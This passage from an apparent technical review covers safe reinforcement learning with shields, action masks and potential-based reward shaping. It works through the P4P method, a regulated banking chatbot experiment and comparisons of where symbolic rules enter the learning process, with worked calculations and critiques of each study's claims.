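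These are large improvements, but they don't guarantee that the agent will never break the rule. A robot that made 50 deliveries a day and broke the rule on 1% of them would enter the corridor every other day on average. The mask depends on an accurate reading, and it ignores how certain the reading is. Suppose a camera image gives a probability of 0.4 that the lobby lies ahead, 0.3 that it is the north end of the corridor, and 0.3 that it is the south end. The mask permits the move because the lobby is the most likely single description, even though the total probability of the corridor is 0.6. The method already computes $\hat P(a \mid s)$, which is 0.4 here, so a designer could block every action with a value below, say, 0.99. The agent would then have fewer actions available, especially early in training, and its safety would still depend on accurate probabilities.

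The masks also block actions based only on whether they are allowed now. A digit can be legal where the agent writes it and still make the puzzle impossible to finish, just as the ramp is legal but leads only to the corridor. The method could supply labels to a shield that looks ahead, but the shield would also receive every label the method misread.

The agent breaks the rules most often at the start of training, before the network has learned to interpret the images. It needs to make some of these mistakes, because illegal moves are its only evidence of what an illegal board looks like. Such mistakes are harmless in a puzzle, but for a robot near people, the examples would have to come from a simulator or from images labelled beforehand.

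## How can a safety shield and a planning reward work together?

A shield removes unsafe actions, but it doesn't help the agent choose among the rest, and it can make a rare reward even rarer. Once a shield blocks the corridor, for example, the delivery robot has to take the longer permitted route, which it is much less likely to find by chance.

*Planning for potential* (den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) combines a shield with a potential. Its method, P4P, derives both from the same safety game. The shield enforces the rules, and the potential rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal by permitted steps. A restraining bolt, by contrast, uses reward to enforce the rules.

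### When the rules forbid what pays best

Shields often speed up learning in tasks where unsafe actions also reduce reward. In one task from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava, so the shield mostly blocks actions that the reward already discourages. With a shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training. Without one, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

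Den Hengst and colleagues argue that such tasks are a special case. Regulators often write a rule because breaking it brings a benefit, while the harm is rare, comes later or falls on someone else. For example, medical guidelines protect a patient's organs during treatment to preserve their health afterwards, which a reward for quick recovery would not take into account. A bank's chatbot finishes sooner if it recommends a product immediately instead of first explaining why it needs to analyse the customer's profile. In these cases, a shield removes the behaviour with the highest reward, and the remaining ways to reach the goal may be longer.

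*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that shielded agents have longer episodes, which improves learning when rewards are rare. Its shields ensure that the agent eventually reaches its target, but they don't limit how many steps this takes. So a shield may speed up learning by preventing early failures or slow it down by making the goal harder to reach.

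### What the three theorems establish

The first theorem in *Planning for potential* shows that the best policy that obeys the rules can match the best policy overall but never beat it, because safe policies are a subset of all policies. For the delivery robot, the best safe policy has a value of 0.630, compared with 0.857 for the best policy overall. The theorem does not limit the size of this gap. It also compares only optimal policies, so a safe agent may still outperform an unsafe one that has learned badly.

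For the other two theorems, den Hengst and colleagues assume a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. The goal is a set of labels, such as *recommendation made*, and the agent reaches it when the labels of its current state and chosen action together include the whole set. The second theorem is that an action that reaches the goal immediately has a higher value than any action that does not. The first has a value of 1, while the other can lead to the goal one move later at best, so its value is at most $\gamma$.

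The third theorem covers actions further from the goal. Let $\Delta(g)$ be the number of steps in the shortest safe path from game state $g$ to the goal, including the final step. If the labels describe only the agent's actions, not its environment, an action that leads to a state with a lower $\Delta$ is worth more. The environment then has no influence on the game and each of the agent's moves is exactly one game step, so an action that leaves $n$ further steps is worth $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this is 0.903 for two steps and 0.857 for three.

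Most tasks do not meet this assumption. The delivery robot's labels describe its location, and one step in its safety game can take five moves. Suppose the permitted eight-move route passes through two halls, while the ten-move route passes only through the lobby. The eight-move route then has one more game step but a higher value, 0.698 compared with 0.630. Den Hengst and colleagues present the theorem as an illustrative case that inspired their algorithm. In other tasks, the distance is only a rough guide to value.

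They also suggest using these distances to predict which rules will reduce the reward. If the rules don't lengthen the shortest path from the start to the goal in the safety game, they expect safe policies to get as much reward as unsafe ones. This test can fail for the same reason. If the corridor and the lobby have one label each, the robot's shortest path has the same number of game steps with or without the rule, yet the rule lowers the robot's reward by 0.227.

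### From the safety game to a potential

The designer supplies a safety specification, an abstract model and a symbolic goal. The goal only has to indicate where high rewards are likely, so it doesn't need to describe the whole task. The program builds the safety game and computes the shield in the way that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced. It then finds $\Delta(g)$ for every safe game state and sets

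$$\Phi(g) = c\,[\Delta(g_0) - \Delta(g)]$$

where $g_0$ is the state in which the game starts and $c$ is a positive scale. The expression in brackets counts the steps of progress since the start. A state that is further from the goal than the start has a negative potential.

During training, the program keeps track of the game state alongside the state of the environment. On each move, the agent picks an action that the shield permits and receives the ordinary reward $r$. The program uses the labels of the present state and the action to find the next game state $g'$. The learner then updates its policy with

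$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(g') - \Phi(g)$$

Den Hengst and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which pays a bonus for labels the agent has not seen. Such a bonus also rewards the agent for moving away from the goal if unfamiliar labels lie in that direction, and it can change the optimal policy because it is not potential-based.

The distances are usually quick to compute because the safety game leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, and the program needs to compute them only once. For a large game, it can put off calculating each state's distance until the agent first reaches that state. However, the search procedure in the article doesn't record which states it has visited, so it would run forever in any game with a loop, such as one where the robot can stay in the depot. A standard shortest-path algorithm, which the article mentions as an alternative,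 avoids this problem.

The other flaw is that the procedure gives safe dead ends a potential of minus infinity. If a storeroom locks behind the robot, for example, no path leads from there to the goal, so the procedure gives the storeroom an infinite distance. Policy invariance requires bounded potentials, so the designer would have to choose a low but finite number instead.

The distances are also calculated as if the environment will respond in the way that most helps the agent, whereas the shield guards against the worst response that the model allows. If a side door to the goal room is open one day in 50, the shortest path may still lead through it. Den Hengst and colleagues argue that an agent rarely experiences such lucky paths, so they have little effect on learning. But on the other 49 days, the robot would still earn shaping reward for walking up to the door, and would lose it only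 when it turned back. This resembles the false door in the flag maze, which badly misled SARSA.

### The car park gate

The article illustrates the method with a car in a car park behind a closed gate. The car can drive or press a button that opens the gate, and its goal is to be outside. The rule is $\neg\mathit{drive}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{open}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until". The car must not drive until the gate is open, but the gate doesn't have to open at all.

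At the start, the goal is three steps away. The car has to press the button, drive out and take one more action, because the program detects the goal from the state in which the car acts. The shield blocks driving while the gate is closed. Pressing the button opens the gate and cuts the distance from 3 to 2, which raises the potential from 0 to $c$ and earns $\gamma c$. Pressing it again leaves the distance at 2 and earns $\gamma c - c$, a small loss.

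With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $c = 1$, the shaping rewards are as follows. The last row applies Grześ's rule that a terminal state has zero potential.

| Action | Distance | Potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 3 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Press it again | 2 to 2 | 1 to 1 | −0.05 |
| Drive out | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.90 |
| Act outside, which ends the episode | 1 to end | 2 to 0 | −2.00 |

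The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is zero with or without the second press, because the starting state has a potential of zero. The second press therefore makes the policy worse only by delaying the ordinary reward. The shaping rewards let the learner detect this before it has ever left the car park.

### Choosing the scale

In theory, $c$ can be any positive number, but it can affect how fast a neural network learns. Den Hengst and colleagues describe two ways to choose it. If the designer has an estimate $\hat R_{\max}$ of the highest reward, then

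$$c = \frac{\hat R_{\max}}{\Delta(g_0)}$$

For the gate, where leaving earns a reward of 1, $c$ is 1/3 and the highest potential is 2/3. This formula always keeps the potentials below the highest reward, which is consistent with Müller and Kudenko's analysis of learners whose values start at zero.

Otherwise, the program can estimate $c$ during training from the agent's total reward over each game step. In the article's example, an agent makes five moves with rewards of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 20. The first three moves complete one game step, for a total of −3. The program averages these totals and reverses the sign, so the bonus for a step roughly offsets the penalties the agent received during it.

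In the example, the last two moves complete a second game step and earn 19 in total. Averaging −3 and 19 gives 8, so $c$ would be −8 and the agent would lose reward for making progress. To prevent this, the program must either leave out the final reward or first shift all rewards to zero or below.

Den Hengst and colleagues recommend such a transformation for tasks where most rewards are zero, because there would otherwise be no costs to average. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the delivery robot's task gives the game step into the lobby a cost of 5 and the step to the goal a cost of 4. The estimate of $c$ is then 4.5, although a delivery is worth only 1. The transformation would also have to shrink the rewards to keep the potentials in proportion.

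### A grid where safety earns nothing

The first experiment used a grid world based on one from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent earned a reward of 1 after visiting four areas in order and 0 otherwise. The rules prohibited entering some cells, but the agent lost no reward for doing so. All agents used tabular Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.95$ and trained for 10,000 episodes, with ten random seeds per method.

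Den Hengst and colleagues compared an agent without rules, an agent with only a shield, and three versions of P4P. One version estimated $c$ during training. The others used fixed values of 0.00001 and 2, far below and far above the calculated average cost of 0.008 per game step. All the agents eventually found the best behaviour, but P4P found it significantly sooner than the agents without a potential. Both fixed values worked slightly better than the estimate, which took time to settle. The size of $c$ made little difference because an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent takes the action with the highest table entry, even if that entry is only slightly higher than the others.

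This was a favourable test for P4P. The abstract model was exact, so every move that brought the agent closer to the goal also reduced the distance in the safety game. With such a model, a planner could have worked out most of the route without any learning. The results show that the potential helps when the distances are right, but they don't show how well it works with a rough model.

### A bank's chatbot

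In the second, harder experiment, a chatbot has to recommend a banking product to a simulated customer and provide the information the customer wants. It can choose among 38 actions. Its state consists of 136 yes-or-no values, which describe the dialogue so far and what the customer seems to prefer. The chatbot receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 20 at the end if it has met the customer's need for information.

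Den Hengst and colleagues took six rules from a real regulatory document and translated them into temporal logic with help from two domain experts. They ranked the rules by how much each hindered a chatbot that acted at random. The table starts with the rule that hindered it most.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| After a recommendation, explain the expected result until the customer understands it | $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{recommend} \to ((\mathit{explain} \lor \mathit{recommend})\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{understood}))$ |
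| After disclosing the customer's profile, do not recommend until the customer has verified it | $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{disclose} \to (\neg\mathit{recommend}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{verified}))$ |
| Do not deviate from the customer's risk profile until the customer confirms this | $\neg\mathit{deviate}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{confirmed}$ |
| Do not recommend until the customer's objective is known | $\neg\mathit{recommend}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{objective}$ |
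| Do not recommend until the profile has been disclosed | $\neg\mathit{recommend}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{disclose}$ |
| Do not recommend until the need for an analysis has been explained | $\neg\mathit{recommend}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{need}$ |

The symbolic goal was only to make a recommendation. In the shortest permitted dialogue, the chatbot explains why it needs an analysis, discloses the profile and makes a recommendation, which takes three chatbot turns if each act has its own turn. The potential guides the chatbot through these steps, but the chatbot learns which product to recommend and what information to give only from the ordinary reward.

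All the agents were deep Q-networks. For each method, den Hengst and colleagues trained five agents with different random seeds on 30,000 dialogues, and tested them on 500 further dialogues after every 1,000. The main results, which den Hengst (2023), in *Learning to Behave*, also reports, are:

| Method | Reward | Accuracy | Violations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no potential | 5.43 | 65.84% | 80.16% | 7.73 |
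| Potential only | 6.43 | 79.60% | 74.00% | 9.49 |
| Shield only | −11.93 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.93 |
| Shield and potential | 5.82 | 79.16% | 0.00% | 10.01 |

Accuracy is the share of dialogues that met the customer's need, so the reward should equal 20 times the accuracy minus the number of turns. This holds for every method, apart from rounding. For example, the reward for the shield with the potential is $20 \times 0.7916 - 10.01 = 5.82$.

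The agents with only a shield never succeeded. The shield stops them from recommending too early, but they still have to discover the steps that make a recommendation permissible. If each of the three acts in the shortest dialogue is just one of the 38 actions, an agent that acts at random would perform them in a permitted order on three given turns about once in 27,000 attempts. It would also have to recommend the right product to receive any reward besides the penalty for each turn.

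The potential alone raised accuracy by almost 14 percentage points but barely reduced violations, which fits the earlier finding that a potential can't make an unsafe policy less rewarding. Adding the shield eliminated the violations and left accuracy almost unchanged. The reward fell by 0.61, of which about 0.52 came from longer dialogues and 0.09 from lower accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for the rewards extend almost 2 points either way, so this drop may be due to chance.

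Den Hengst and colleagues write on a poster about the method that "P4P nullifies costs for being safe!" The results support a weaker claim, that the rules did not detectably reduce the agent's reward in this task. By the first theorem, they can reduce it in other tasks. The delivery robot loses about a quarter of its best value by obeying its rule, and no potential can restore that. The theorem also implies that the unrestricted agent with no potential had not yet found its best policy, since it earned slightly less than the safe agent with one. The two results therefore reflect how quickly the agents learned more than how the rules affect reward in the long run.

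The scale of the potential mattered more in this task than in the grid. Den Hengst and colleagues tried a low value of 1, equal to the penalty for a single turn, and a high value of 8. Agents with $c = 8$ learned faster, but both groups ended with similar results. A likely reason for the faster learning is that with $c = 1$, the first step of progress adds just under 1 to the reward, slightly less than the turn penalty, while with $c = 8$ the added reward clearly exceeds the penalty. By Müller and Kudenko's analysis, a learner whose values start near zero would at first favor that step only with $c = 8$. The formula for $c$ would give $20/3$, or about 6.7, if the shortest dialogue has three turns.

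When the rules were tested separately and added one by one, P4P did about as well as the shield alone, or better, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. This supports the explanation that extra required steps cause the shield's difficulty.

The experiment shows that the shielded learner needed help, but not that distances in the safety game are the best form of help, because it didn't test another source of guidance, such as a plan-based potential or a few example dialogues. All the agents also used the same settings, chosen from twelve combinations, and these may not have been the best settings for the agents with only a shield. More random exploration, for example, might have given those agents a few early successes.

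### How far the optimality guarantee reaches

Den Hengst and colleagues claim that P4P uses the symbolic knowledge "without overly biasing the learner" and preserves optimality even if the goal is incomplete or incorrect. This is true of the potential under certain conditions, but not of the whole method, because the guarantee covers only policies that the shield permits. With P4P, the delivery robot should converge to the permitted route, as it would with the shield alone. If the designer picks a misleading goal, learning may take longer, but the best permitted policy stays the same. A mistake in the rules or the abstract model is more serious because it also changes which actions the shield removes.

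The learner must also observe the game state, because the potential depends on what has happened so far, which the state of the environment may not show. Suppose the delivery robot has to collect a badge at a desk before it enters the lobby. The goal is then four game steps away at the start, and the formula gives $c = 0.25$. Going to the desk for the first time earns $0.95 \times 0.25 = 0.2375$. Going there again with the badge earns $-0.0125$. If the robot's table lists only its position, the same entry covers both cases, and the robot can't learn to go to the desk once and then leave.

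The algorithm as printed updates the policy with the environment's state and does not mention the game state. This probably did not affect the experiments, because an agent that knew only its position could not have learned to visit four areas in order, and the chatbot's state includes the history of the dialogue. In a new task, the designer should add the game state to the learner's input. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this explicitly in a related method, defining the learner's states as pairs $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $q$ is the state of the automaton that tracks the rule. When a rule depends on past events, a policy based only on $s$ may be unable to meet the safety limit, or may obtain less reward than it could.

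Terminal states must also have a potential of zero. The printed algorithm adds $\gamma\Phi(g') - \Phi(g)$ on every move, including the last. At the gate, the shaping reward for the final action would then be $-0.10$ instead of $-2$, and the shaping rewards for the shortest route would add up to 1.71 instead of 0. This does no harm in the car park, because leaving is the only way to end the episode and the extra reward is larger the sooner the car leaves.

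If an episode can end in failure, the leftover potential can change how policies rank. With $c = 8$, a chatbot that has made two steps of progress has a potential of 16. If it keeps this when the dialogue fails, it scores much higher than if it had given up at the start, although the extra turns achieved nothing. A successful dialogue should still rank highest, because it makes at least as much progress and also earns 20, so the effect on the experiment was probably small.

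One result suggests that the program left the terminal potential in place. In the grid, the highest scale was 2 and the goal reward was 1. After ten steps of progress, the potential would be 20, so a final move into a state with zero potential would earn $1 - 20 = -19$. By Müller and Kudenko's analysis, this penalty should make a learner whose table starts at zero avoid the goal at first. But the agents with this scale were among the fastest.

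Estimating $c$ during training creates another problem. When the estimate changes, so does the potential, and some of the rewards that a deep Q-network has stored were computed with an old value of $c$. This should matter less once the estimate has settled.

Within these limits, P4P's shield and potential each make up for a weakness in the other. A shield with a correct model would have blocked the fatal moves of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents in the lava grid, so the misleading straight-line potential could only have wasted time. P4P's potential rewards the agent for taking required steps that it would have to find by chance with the shield alone.

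### Beyond the simulated customer

Den Hengst and colleagues trained and tested the chatbot only with a simulated customer, using a simulator they describe as learned. In the thesis, den Hengst acknowledges that the dialogue simulator used to train personalised chatbots, although tuned on real data, can't conclusively show how well they would do with real people. The same caution applies to P4P, because real customers may misunderstand a disclosure, change their objective halfway through or leave after several mandatory explanations.

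The violation rate of zero also depends on the simulation. The shield relies on labels that show when a customer has verified the profile or understood an explanation, and the simulator can supply these without error. With a real customer, a program would have to infer them from what the person writes. If it wrongly labeled "I see" as understanding, the shield would let the chatbot move on, and a count based on the same labels would miss the violation. Den Hengst identifies the accuracy of the labels as an assumption to relax. Without accurate labels, the game state becomes uncertain, so the distance to the goal would also have to be estimated.

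Five training runs per method are enough to establish the gap between 0% and 79% accuracy but not small differences in reward. ING, a Dutch bank, funded the study and employed den Hengst, although the article declares no conflict of interest. A bank has an interest in showing that chatbots can obey financial regulations without performing worse. The funding makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

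No independent replication seems to have appeared. Goodall and Belardinelli note that reward shaping, which speeds up learning in related automata-based methods, could also be applied in their shielding framework.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), an earlier paper by another team, also comb​ines shields with rewards for getting closer to a target. It describes such rewards for six simulated tasks, with the final evaluation on the original, sparse rewards. People chose the distance measure for each task, such as how far the agent was from its destination. P4P saves this work by deriving its distances automatically from the rules and the model, and these distances also count the steps that the rules require.

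A shield can also guide the learner without adding reward. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or with one chosen by a fixed backup controller. Neither method accounts for the reward that the replacement will lead to. Their shield simulates safe continuations and uses the predictions to update the agent's Q-values near its current state. This requires a model that predicts the results of actions, whereas P4P requires only knowledge of which labels can follow one another.

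Both of P4P's components need that knowledge before training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead revises its shield as the agent gathers data, and reports that this creates trade-offs between safety and exploration, because the agent may need to try actions that the current shield forbids. If P4P used such a shield, each revision could change the distances in the safety game, and the program would then have to recompute the potentials and update the stored rewards.

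## Where in the learning process should symbolic rules enter?

P4P uses its symbolic knowledge twice, as a shield on the actions and as a potential added to the reward. A designer can also build rules into how the agent explores, how it compares Q-values, or the neural network itself. In several 2026 studies that compare these options, the choice matters most when a rule is wrong.

### One set of preconditions in three places

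Oswald and colleagues give the same rules to a learner in three ways. They divide actions into navigation actions, which only move the agent, and structural actions, such as picking up a key or closing a gripper, which change the world. Only structural actions have preconditions.

The first version, the verifier, checks the rules only after training, when the policy is in use. If the policy proposes a structural action whose precondition fails, the verifier cancels it. If the policy proposes no structural action and exactly one is legal, the verifier executes it. The second version, the enforcer, applies the rules from the first training step. The policy learns only where to go, and the rules trigger each structural action as soon as the agent is in the right place. In the third version, the learner, an extra part of the network receives the symbolic facts as input and learns to reproduce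 the rules, but nothing checks its choices afterwards.

The first test was the two-room maze from MiniGrid, a set of grid tasks. The agent has to get the key from a closed box, unlock the door, and then put the key down so that its hands are free to pick up the ball. All versions used PPO with the same exploration bonus and amount of training. The return in the last column is lower when the agent takes longer.

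| Version | Success rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 88.8% ± 6.1 | 0.83 |
| Verifier | 90.0% ± 8.4 | 0.84 |
| Enforcer | 98.2% ± 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Learner | 93.8% ± 7.3 | 0.88 |

Only the enforcer's lead is clear. The verifier's gain of 1.2 percentage points is much smaller than the spread, and the learner's gain of 5 points is also within it. The verifier can correct the policy only in states the policy already reaches, so it can't help an agent that never finds the box.

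The second test, Fetch, required a simulated robot arm to grasp a cube and hold it at a target. The standard algorithm for this task already succeeded about 97% of the time, and all three versions ended at the same level. The enforcer and the learner got there after roughly 100,000 steps, compared with 250,000 without rules. Oswald and colleagues describe this as about twice as fast. These results come from three runs per version. The verifier could not speed up learning because it acts only after training.

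A third test used a street map of Astoria in New York, with 741 nodes, on which a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers. On 5,000 trips between unfamiliar places, the verifier succeeded in 70.8%, the enforcer in 68.4% and the learner in 64.0%, even though the learner trained for six times as long. The test had no baseline without rules, because the network learned only to navigate and relied on the rules for picking up and dropping off passengers.

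Only the verifier and the enforcer ensure that no structural action happens without its precondition. In both, a program checks the precondition just before the action and cancels the action if the precondition is not met, whatever the network has learned. The learner's network only approximates the rules, so it can choose an illegal action.

This guarantee depends on the rules and symbolic facts being correct. The verifier also offers no protection during training, when a real robot might drop or crush something. The rules cover only structural actions, so neither version would stop the delivery robot from entering the forbidden corridor, which is a navigation action.

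### Was it the blocking that helped?

The enforcer blocks illegal actions, but it also carries out legal ones automatically. Oswald and colleagues attribute the faster learning on Fetch mainly to this second effect, since the agent never has to learn that it should grasp. They did not test a version that only blocks, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from blocking.

Triggering actions automatically also requires more knowledge than blocking them does. An agent holding a key can put it down almost anywhere, so if the rules triggered every possible action, the agent would drop the key as soon as it picked it up. The preconditions can prevent this by referring to subgoals as well as physical facts, but then they contain part of a plan.

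Blocking can help by itself, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show. They trained PPO agents in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, with and without a mask that removed invalid actions. An unmasked agent tries to descend in places without stairs, and each failure lowers the probability of descending. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the probability also falls at stairs that the agent has not reached yet. For a simplified policy, they prove that after $T$ updates

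$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $s^*$ is the unvisited state in which action $a$ would be valid, $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the accumulated effect of the failures elsewhere.

In Craftax, the probability that unmasked agents would descend at stairs fell from 1/43 (0.023) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. With the largest network, these agents eventually recovered to an average return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents, so masking mostly saved time. A verifier can't prevent this problem because it is applied only after the network has finished training.

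### The same knowledge as a reward

Oswald and colleagues did not test a version that received the preconditions as a reward, so their study can't show whether enforcing rules works better than using them to bias the reward.

Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, made a similar comparison with different rules, a graph of simple facts such as that a key opens a door. Syed gave the graph to PPO agents as extra inputs, as an action mask that only blocks actions, or as a potential that rose when the agent held the key, saw an open door or saw the goal. In a 5×5 grid with a key and a locked door, 21 of 30 runs succeeded without the graph, 26 with the mask and 29 with the potential. The average score over training, from 0 to 1, was 0.39 without the graph, 0.69 with the mask and 0.65 with the potential. The extra inputs made little difference, probably because they repeated what the agent could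 already see.

The mask and the potential differed much more when the knowledge was incomplete or wrong. Three facts in the graph mattered for the task, and Syed removed some of them or replaced them with false ones. The table shows the average score over training in 15 runs. Agents without the graph scored 0.39.

| Relevant facts in the graph | Potential | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 |
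| One correct | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Two correct | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Three correct | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Three false | 0.42 | 0.00 |

A missing fact was so harmful because the mask forbids picking up the key if the graph leaves it out but lists other objects that the agent can pick up. With no relevant facts, or with three false ones, the mask blocked 82% of the agent's chances to take the key or open the door. Syed notes that other ways of handling missing facts may be less fragile.

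The potential did not work with every learner. With tabular Q-learning, the mask still helped, but runs with the potential solved the task at most 2% of the time, compared with 53% without it. The size of the potential explains only part of this failure. At the scale used for PPO, an agent that holds the key and sees the goal has a potential of at least 1, so its final move earns slightly less than zero. At a fifth of that scale, the final move earns a positive reward, but the agents still failed.

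Syed also tried a softer mask, which makes rejected actions less likely instead of impossible. With one correct fact, it raised the success rate from 30% to 47%, and with two, from 45% to 67%. With all three correct facts, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the hard mask. With three false facts, it succeeded only 10% of the time.

### Tilting exploration and rescaling Q-values

Rules can also recommend actions without forbidding the others. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) take rules that earlier researchers had learned from small, easy versions of a task and use them to guide a deep Q-network in harder versions. One rule recommends picking up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent's hands are empty. Such rules form a partial policy because they recommend nothing in many states.

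In each state, the program finds the recommended actions and gives every action a weight,

$$w_a = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if the rules recommend } a\\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and then scales the weights to sum to 1. The number $\rho$ expresses confidence in the rules, and Veronese and colleagues set it to 0.8. When the agent explores, it draws its action according to these weights. With five actions, one of them recommended, the recommended action has a probability of $0.8/(0.8 + 4 \times 0.2) = 50\%$, compared with 20% under ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration.

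When the agent is not exploring, the program multiplies each Q-value by

$$k_a = 1 + \varepsilon\,w_a$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest result. The rule for updating the network stays the same, so the network still estimates the values of the original task. As $\varepsilon$ falls during training, the agent explores less and the rescaling becomes weaker.

The influence shrinks but does not disappear, because $\varepsilon$ stopped at 0.05 in the office tasks and at 0.3 in the DoorKey grids. Suppose a rule recommends that the delivery robot start along the permitted route. That first move has a Q-value of 0.774, and the first move into the corridor has 0.857. With four directions and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the rescaled values are 0.906 and 0.894, so the robot takes the permitted route. Once $\varepsilon$ drops below about 0.26, it takes the corridor. The lasting influence happens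 to help here, but if the rule were wrong, a robot with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would keep choosing the recommended action even when another was worth up to 12% more.

The multiplication also works only if Q-values are positive. Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 and both actions have a value of −10. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the recommended action's value becomes −11.7 and the other's becomes −10.4, so the recommended action ranks lower. This should rarely happen in these benchmarks, where no reward is negative, but a designer would need to change the formula for tasks with penalties.

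Veronese and colleagues compared their guided agent with a plain deep Q-network and with a reward machine, an automaton that gives the agent extra reward for progress through the task. They ran each method five times. In an 8×8 DoorKey grid with one key, all three did about equally well. With two or four keys, of which only one fits, the guided agent earned more than twice the return of the plain network. In a 16×16 grid with one or two keys, only the guided agent earned an acceptable return, and with four keys all the methods did badly. The guided agent earned the highest average return in two office tasks, although its rules came from simpler tasks.

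Rescaling the Q-values accounted for most of the benefit in the 8×8 grid with four keys. An agent with rescaling alone did almost as well as one with both changes, while tilted exploration alone mainly gave a faster start. Confidence values of 0.5 or below, or close to 1, gave worse results. Reducing $\varepsilon$ faster and further also hurt performance, so the agent seems to have needed the rules for much of its training in this task.

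### Joining rules to PPO

PPO has no separate exploration step, because it draws every action from the network's probabilities. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* therefore adds rules of the same kind in two other ways.

The first, H-PPO-Product, changes the probabilities when the agent acts. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for action $a$, the agent draws from

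$$\tilde\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{m_t(a)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_t}$$

where $m_t$ is $1 + \lambda\varepsilon_t$ for recommended actions and 1 for all others. Dividing by $Z_t$, the total of these products over all actions, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor $\varepsilon_t$ falls during training. The confidence $\lambda$ is at most 1, so a recommendation can at most double an action's weight. Four equally likely moves would then have probabilities of 0.4 for the recommended one and 0.2 for each of the others. If the network has learned to give the recommended move only 1%, the rules raise this to just under 2%. A bad recommendation therefore loses most of its effect once the network has learned to avoid it.

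The second method, H-PPO-SymLoss, leaves the choice of action alone and changes the training objective. Ordinary PPO compares an action's new probability with its probability under the policy that collected the data, and limits how far one update can move it. SymLoss adds a second term that compares the new probability with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ based on the rules. This policy uses weights of $\eta$ for recommended actions and $1-\eta$ for the others, scaled to sum to 1. With $u_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the new term and the total loss are

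$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sym}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(u_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t, 0.8, 1.2)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - \Theta\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{sym}}$$

Here $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average, the clip function keeps $u_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and $\Theta$ sets the strength of the rules.

Suppose $\eta = 0.8$ and the rules recommend one of five actions. The reference policy gives that action a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. If the recommended action works well, the new term raises its probability to at most 0.6. If another action works well, the term raises that action's probability to at most 0.15. If the recommended action works badly, the term lowers its probability to no lower than 0.4. The ordinary PPO term can still move the agent past these limits, because its comparison policy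 changes after every update.

In the main experiments, the influence of both methods faded to zero. The printed formula subtracts 0.4 at every time step, which would end the influence after three steps. The 0.4 more likely means that the influence fades over the first 40% of training, which is what a similar setting means in the work on Q-networks.

The two methods succeeded in different tasks. In the 16×16 DoorKey grid with four keys, only Product came close to the best possible return. In the harder office tasks, Product learned fastest at first, but SymLoss ended with the highest return. In WaterWorld, the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in the right order. With two colour sequences, Product reached a return of nearly 0.6, while SymLoss did worse than plain PPO. With three sequences, only Product achieved higher returns. SymLoss seems to help an agent improve on earlier successes,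 but it does little to produce the first ones.

Some of the rules were incomplete. In one office task, the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail, but the rules covered only coffee, so they recommended going to the office before the agent had the mail. Product levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65 in this task, even though the rules no longer had any influence by then. The early recommendations may have left the agent with a habit it did not unlearn. Incomplete rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because Product also levelled off too early in a patrol task whose rules covered every room.

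In both sets of experiments, guided agents generally outperformed agents with a reward machine. This is weak evidence against potential-based shaping. In the PPO experiments, the reward machine gave rewards for following recommendations and for progress. The paper does not describe these rewards as potentials, so they may have changed the best policy.

### Which mistakes can the learner undo?

A rule can reject an action the agent needs or favour a harmful one. Whether the agent can recover depends on whether it can still try the alternatives and whether what it learns can override the rule. The table is based on the assumption that the reward reflects the harm.

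| Method | Rule rejects a useful action | Rule favours a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | The agent can try it and learn its value | The agent can learn to avoid it |
| H-PPO-Product or SymLoss, fading to zero | The agent can try it, though early habits may last | The agent can learn to avoid it, though early habits may last |
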